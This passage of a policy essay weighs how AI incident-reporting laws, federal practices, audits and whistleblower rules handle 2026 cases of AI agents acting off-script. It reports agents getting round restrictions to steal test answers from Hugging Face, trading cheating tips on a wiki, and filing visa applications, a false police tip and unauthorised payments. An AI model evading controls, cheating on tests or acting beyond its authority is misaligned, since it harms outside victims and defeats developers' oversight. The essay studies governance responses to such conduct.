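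California also requires little in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too.

### The Hugging Face breach and the wiki

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it may not have required a report. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories of reportable incident require actual harm on a scale that nobody suffered. The fourth covers deception and has three conditions, each of which they found uncertain in this case.

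The agents may have been deceiving OpenAI when they got round their restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, or they may simply have been using every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The message boards that OpenAI later described make it more plausible that the agents subverted controls, but don't prove that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

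The condition about testing is easier to meet, because OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The breach showed that agents could plan and carry out an attack by themselves, but the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena think this is a long way from the mass injury or destruction that the law is meant to cover. They also object that the definition depends on whether a model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown. A company often can't know either until someone has investigated, yet the purpose of a report is to start the investigation.

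The wiki case, in which agents exchanged cheating tips on a dormant German website, fits the definition even less well, because it would be hard to argue that the tips showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Cheating on a developer's tests could count as deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had presumably not set up the tests to see whether agents would take over a website. Even so, OpenAI could probably have kept the case to itself without breaking California's law.

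European law is not much clearer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack, because nobody died or was injured and the agents did no serious harm to infrastructure, rights or property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code gave OpenAI until 25 July to report it, five days after the company discovered that its agents were involved.

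Other American laws fill few of the gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet done concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule mainly covers threats to a company's own systems. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed. Those laws could cover some break-ins by agents, but most of the break-ins reported so far exposed no personal data.

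### Demands and proposals in autumn 2026

In October Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, it called this a critical national security duty and said it would not tolerate late reports. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. A few days later the task force chose a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting incidents to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

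On 16 October the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count.

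This definition would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki, without anyone having to argue about whether they involved deception or catastrophe. It would also cover the agent that spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet, because the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The agencies separately define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Many harmless control incidents would also be near misses in the ordinary sense.

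The practices also recommend ways to detect incidents, including logs that agents can't alter and "canaries", markers that raise an alarm if an agent turns up where it should not be. After an incident, the company should meet any legal duty to report and voluntarily share details with NIST and the National Security Agency. It should also tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

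An executive at the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's practices neglect the victims. He said four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. The practices are written mainly for companies that train or test agents, and the victims were doing neither when the agents reached them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such victims, but the objection is sound, because a website owner gains little from a report to NIST if nobody passes it on.

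California went further on 18 September. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill two years earlier that required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but after the summer's break-ins he ordered state agencies to recommend similar measures and to widen the list of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order supports (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform, because it responded to incidents that had become public. Newsom may also have had other motives, since he is a likely candidate for president and was criticising Donald Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

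Newsom's advisers' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more kinds of incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The report also proposed letting the state order a model's immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. A developer could challenge the order in court. After every shutdown, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

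None of this was law by the end of November. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly. In Congress, one member had introduced a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

### What a shorter deadline can do

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion in August 2026. If the 48-hour deadline had also applied to telling victims, Australia would have heard at least eight days earlier than it did, and possibly a month earlier. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The deadline would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI announced its part within a day.

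A reporting deadline does little about an incident that the developer has not noticed. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, and told the police in early October. The police complained about the whole delay, but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a 48-hour reporting rule would have shortened it by several days at most.

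A strict reporting deadline can discourage companies from searching their logs, much as a duty to report blood test results can discourage laboratories from testing. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and to search their records at set intervals, so that failing to look is also a violation. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps when a company suspects an incident but avoids confirming it, but not when the company has no suspicions because it never looked.

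Very short deadlines also produce poor reports, because the people who understand the incident are still trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first, followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for it. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way. After the first report, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

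### Who should hear about a near miss

Few people in this debate defend keeping a serious accident entirely secret. The main disagreements are about near misses and about whether a company should tell the public, the government or only its competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, favours voluntary sharing of information about near misses among companies. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish such sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant for learning, whereas a report is a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets a legal definition.

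TWA 514 is a good argument for the Forum's position. Pilots at other airlines needed United's warning most, and a quick message from United to TWA might have saved the flight. Engineers at a competing AI company would also understand a technical account better than most officials or newspaper readers, and could check their own systems the same day.

But a private exchange between developers leaves out the victims. Even if OpenAI had told every other developer about the early signs it saw in May, Hugging Face would not necessarily have heard. Companies also decide what to share with competitors, and nobody outside can check what they withhold.

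Reporting incidents to a government in confidence deals with some of this. Officials can compare reports from several companies, warn possible victims and demand more detail. Companies may be more candid if they know their reports will not appear in the press. California has chosen this approach and exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor an annual summary without names.

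The exemption closes one route by which earlier incidents were exposed. A small watchdog group exposed the infections at Texas A&M by requesting records under a similar Texas law. If a Californian official received an alarming report and did nothing, no such group could obtain the report, and both the incident and the regulator's inaction would stay hidden.

A regulator that receives a report may also lack the power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency with limited authority, and want them to reach legislators, the federal government and close allies. They criticise provisions, such as those in Illinois, that restrict how states share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade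 secrets and security.

Public disclosure lets people help even if no official thought to consult them. In July, outside experts, including employees of competing companies, worked out which facts about the Hugging Face breach were missing. Disclosure also lets a company's customers and neighbours judge whether it is careful. But a full account may describe a weakness that other attackers could use, which is a reason to delay the technical details until the weakness is repaired. That risk does not justify concealing that an incident happened, especially from the victim.

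Readers may also misunderstand what a company publishes. Many people took Facebook's figure of one in three to apply to all teenage girls. A long list of incidents can also make a company that searches carefully look worse than one that does not. The best remedy is probably to require every developer to search and publish in the same way, so that readers can compare the lists. Keeping the lists secret would avoid the misunderstanding but would also protect companies that do not search.

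The risk of lawsuits is a more serious obstacle to candour. Hoefer points out that a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Nothing in SB 53 prevents the state from using a report against the company that filed it. The attorney general enforces the law and sued OpenAI in November. American pilots distrusted the FAA's 1975 scheme for a similar reason.

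### How far the aviation model carries over

Aviation solved this problem by having one body study incidents and a separate body punish violations. AI regulators could do the same by sending near-miss reports to an agency that can publish lessons but cannot impose fines. In the United States, NIST seems closest to such an agency because it writes standards but does not enforce them. Under the October practices, however, the information would also go to the National Security Agency.

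Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands. A report about an unreleased model that spent two months on a German wiki would identify the company to anyone who followed the field. Anonymous reports about AI would therefore have to leave out many of the details that make a near miss instructive, or readers could guess the source.

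In aviation, an individual pilot or mechanic can report to NASA without the airline's permission, while AI incident laws mostly rely on the company to report itself. The company may be worried about contracts, investors and lawsuits. An engineer who saw an AI agent misbehave might be more willing to describe it if individuals could report confidentially.

Another FAA scheme may be a better model for companies. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA finds out, stops it at once and makes a lasting repair that the agency accepts. A similar rule might have encouraged OpenAI to report the wiki before Reuters found it.

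Such protection should have limits. Pilots lose theirs if they break the rules on purpose or have an accident. Similarly, a developer could keep its name out of the news if an agent escaped from a test but did nothing outside. If the agent entered another organisation's computers, the developer would have to tell that organisation immediately and the public soon afterwards. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, recommends including near misses in reporting and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. No AI reporting system has run long enough to show whether these two aims can be combined. The evidence from aviation comes from an industry where far more people file reports and failures are much better understood.

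### Reports on internal use

California also requires large developers to report on risk even when no incident has occurred. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI models. The summaries matter because developers usually have more capable models internally than they sell, and may run them with fewer safeguards.

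METR has argued that regular reports remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. They could also give companies a fixed occasion to search their logs, which would shorten detection lags. But Californian law requires companies to summarise their assessments and specifies little about how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards, a company can do less work and so have less to report. The summaries are confidential, like the incident reports, and Californian officials must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

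The governor's advisers also proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This rule would be harder to avoid because an auditor could check the figure, whereas a judgement about catastrophic risk depends heavily on who makes it.

### Auditors

An outside auditor can find an incident that the company missed or preferred not to disclose. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom sped up two new laws in September, one setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models and the other creating a register of auditors. His advisers propose making verification compulsory throughout training and use, and having auditors give their unredacted findings to the state. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, by contrast, lets OpenAI ask Apollo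 to remove confidential information from its reports.

Auditors need independence as well as access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want to keep working with them. Boeing's authorised representatives, who certified aircraft for the FAA while working for Boeing, were under a stronger form of the same pressure. The advisers therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies and should be able to revoke the licence of an auditor who loses independence or lacks expertise.

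Assigning auditors would remove one source of pressure, but few organisations have the skills to examine frontier models, so the same few would keep auditing the same companies. An auditor also sees only what the company's records contain. OpenAI's security team wiped the agents' message board in July without knowing what it was, and an auditor who arrived the next day might have found little trace of it. Audits will therefore be useful only if companies follow the federal advice to preserve evidence and keep logs that agents can't alter.

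### Whistleblowers

If a company neither reports an incident nor lets an auditor see enough to find it, insiders are the last resort for bringing it to light. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

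Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Every month, the developer must tell the employee who raised a concern what it has done about it, and at least once a quarter it must share the concerns with directors. This could help a warning reach directors who would otherwise not hear it, but only if the danger is serious enough to qualify.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frances Haugen's job was unrelated to the research on teenagers that she copied, so someone in her position would probably not be covered. Other employees in California still have an older right to report violations of the law, but most of the unauthorised actions of 2026 may not have violated any reporting law.

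The governor's advisers recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees. Both groups have produced witnesses before. Arturo Béjar was a contractor when he worked on the studies of young Instagram users that he later described in court, and Haugen had left Facebook by the time she testified. The protection would still cover only reports to managers and government offices, not to newspapers. To be protected, the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the wiki would have to go to an official instead. Otherwise, they would have to keep relying on reporters to keep their names secret.
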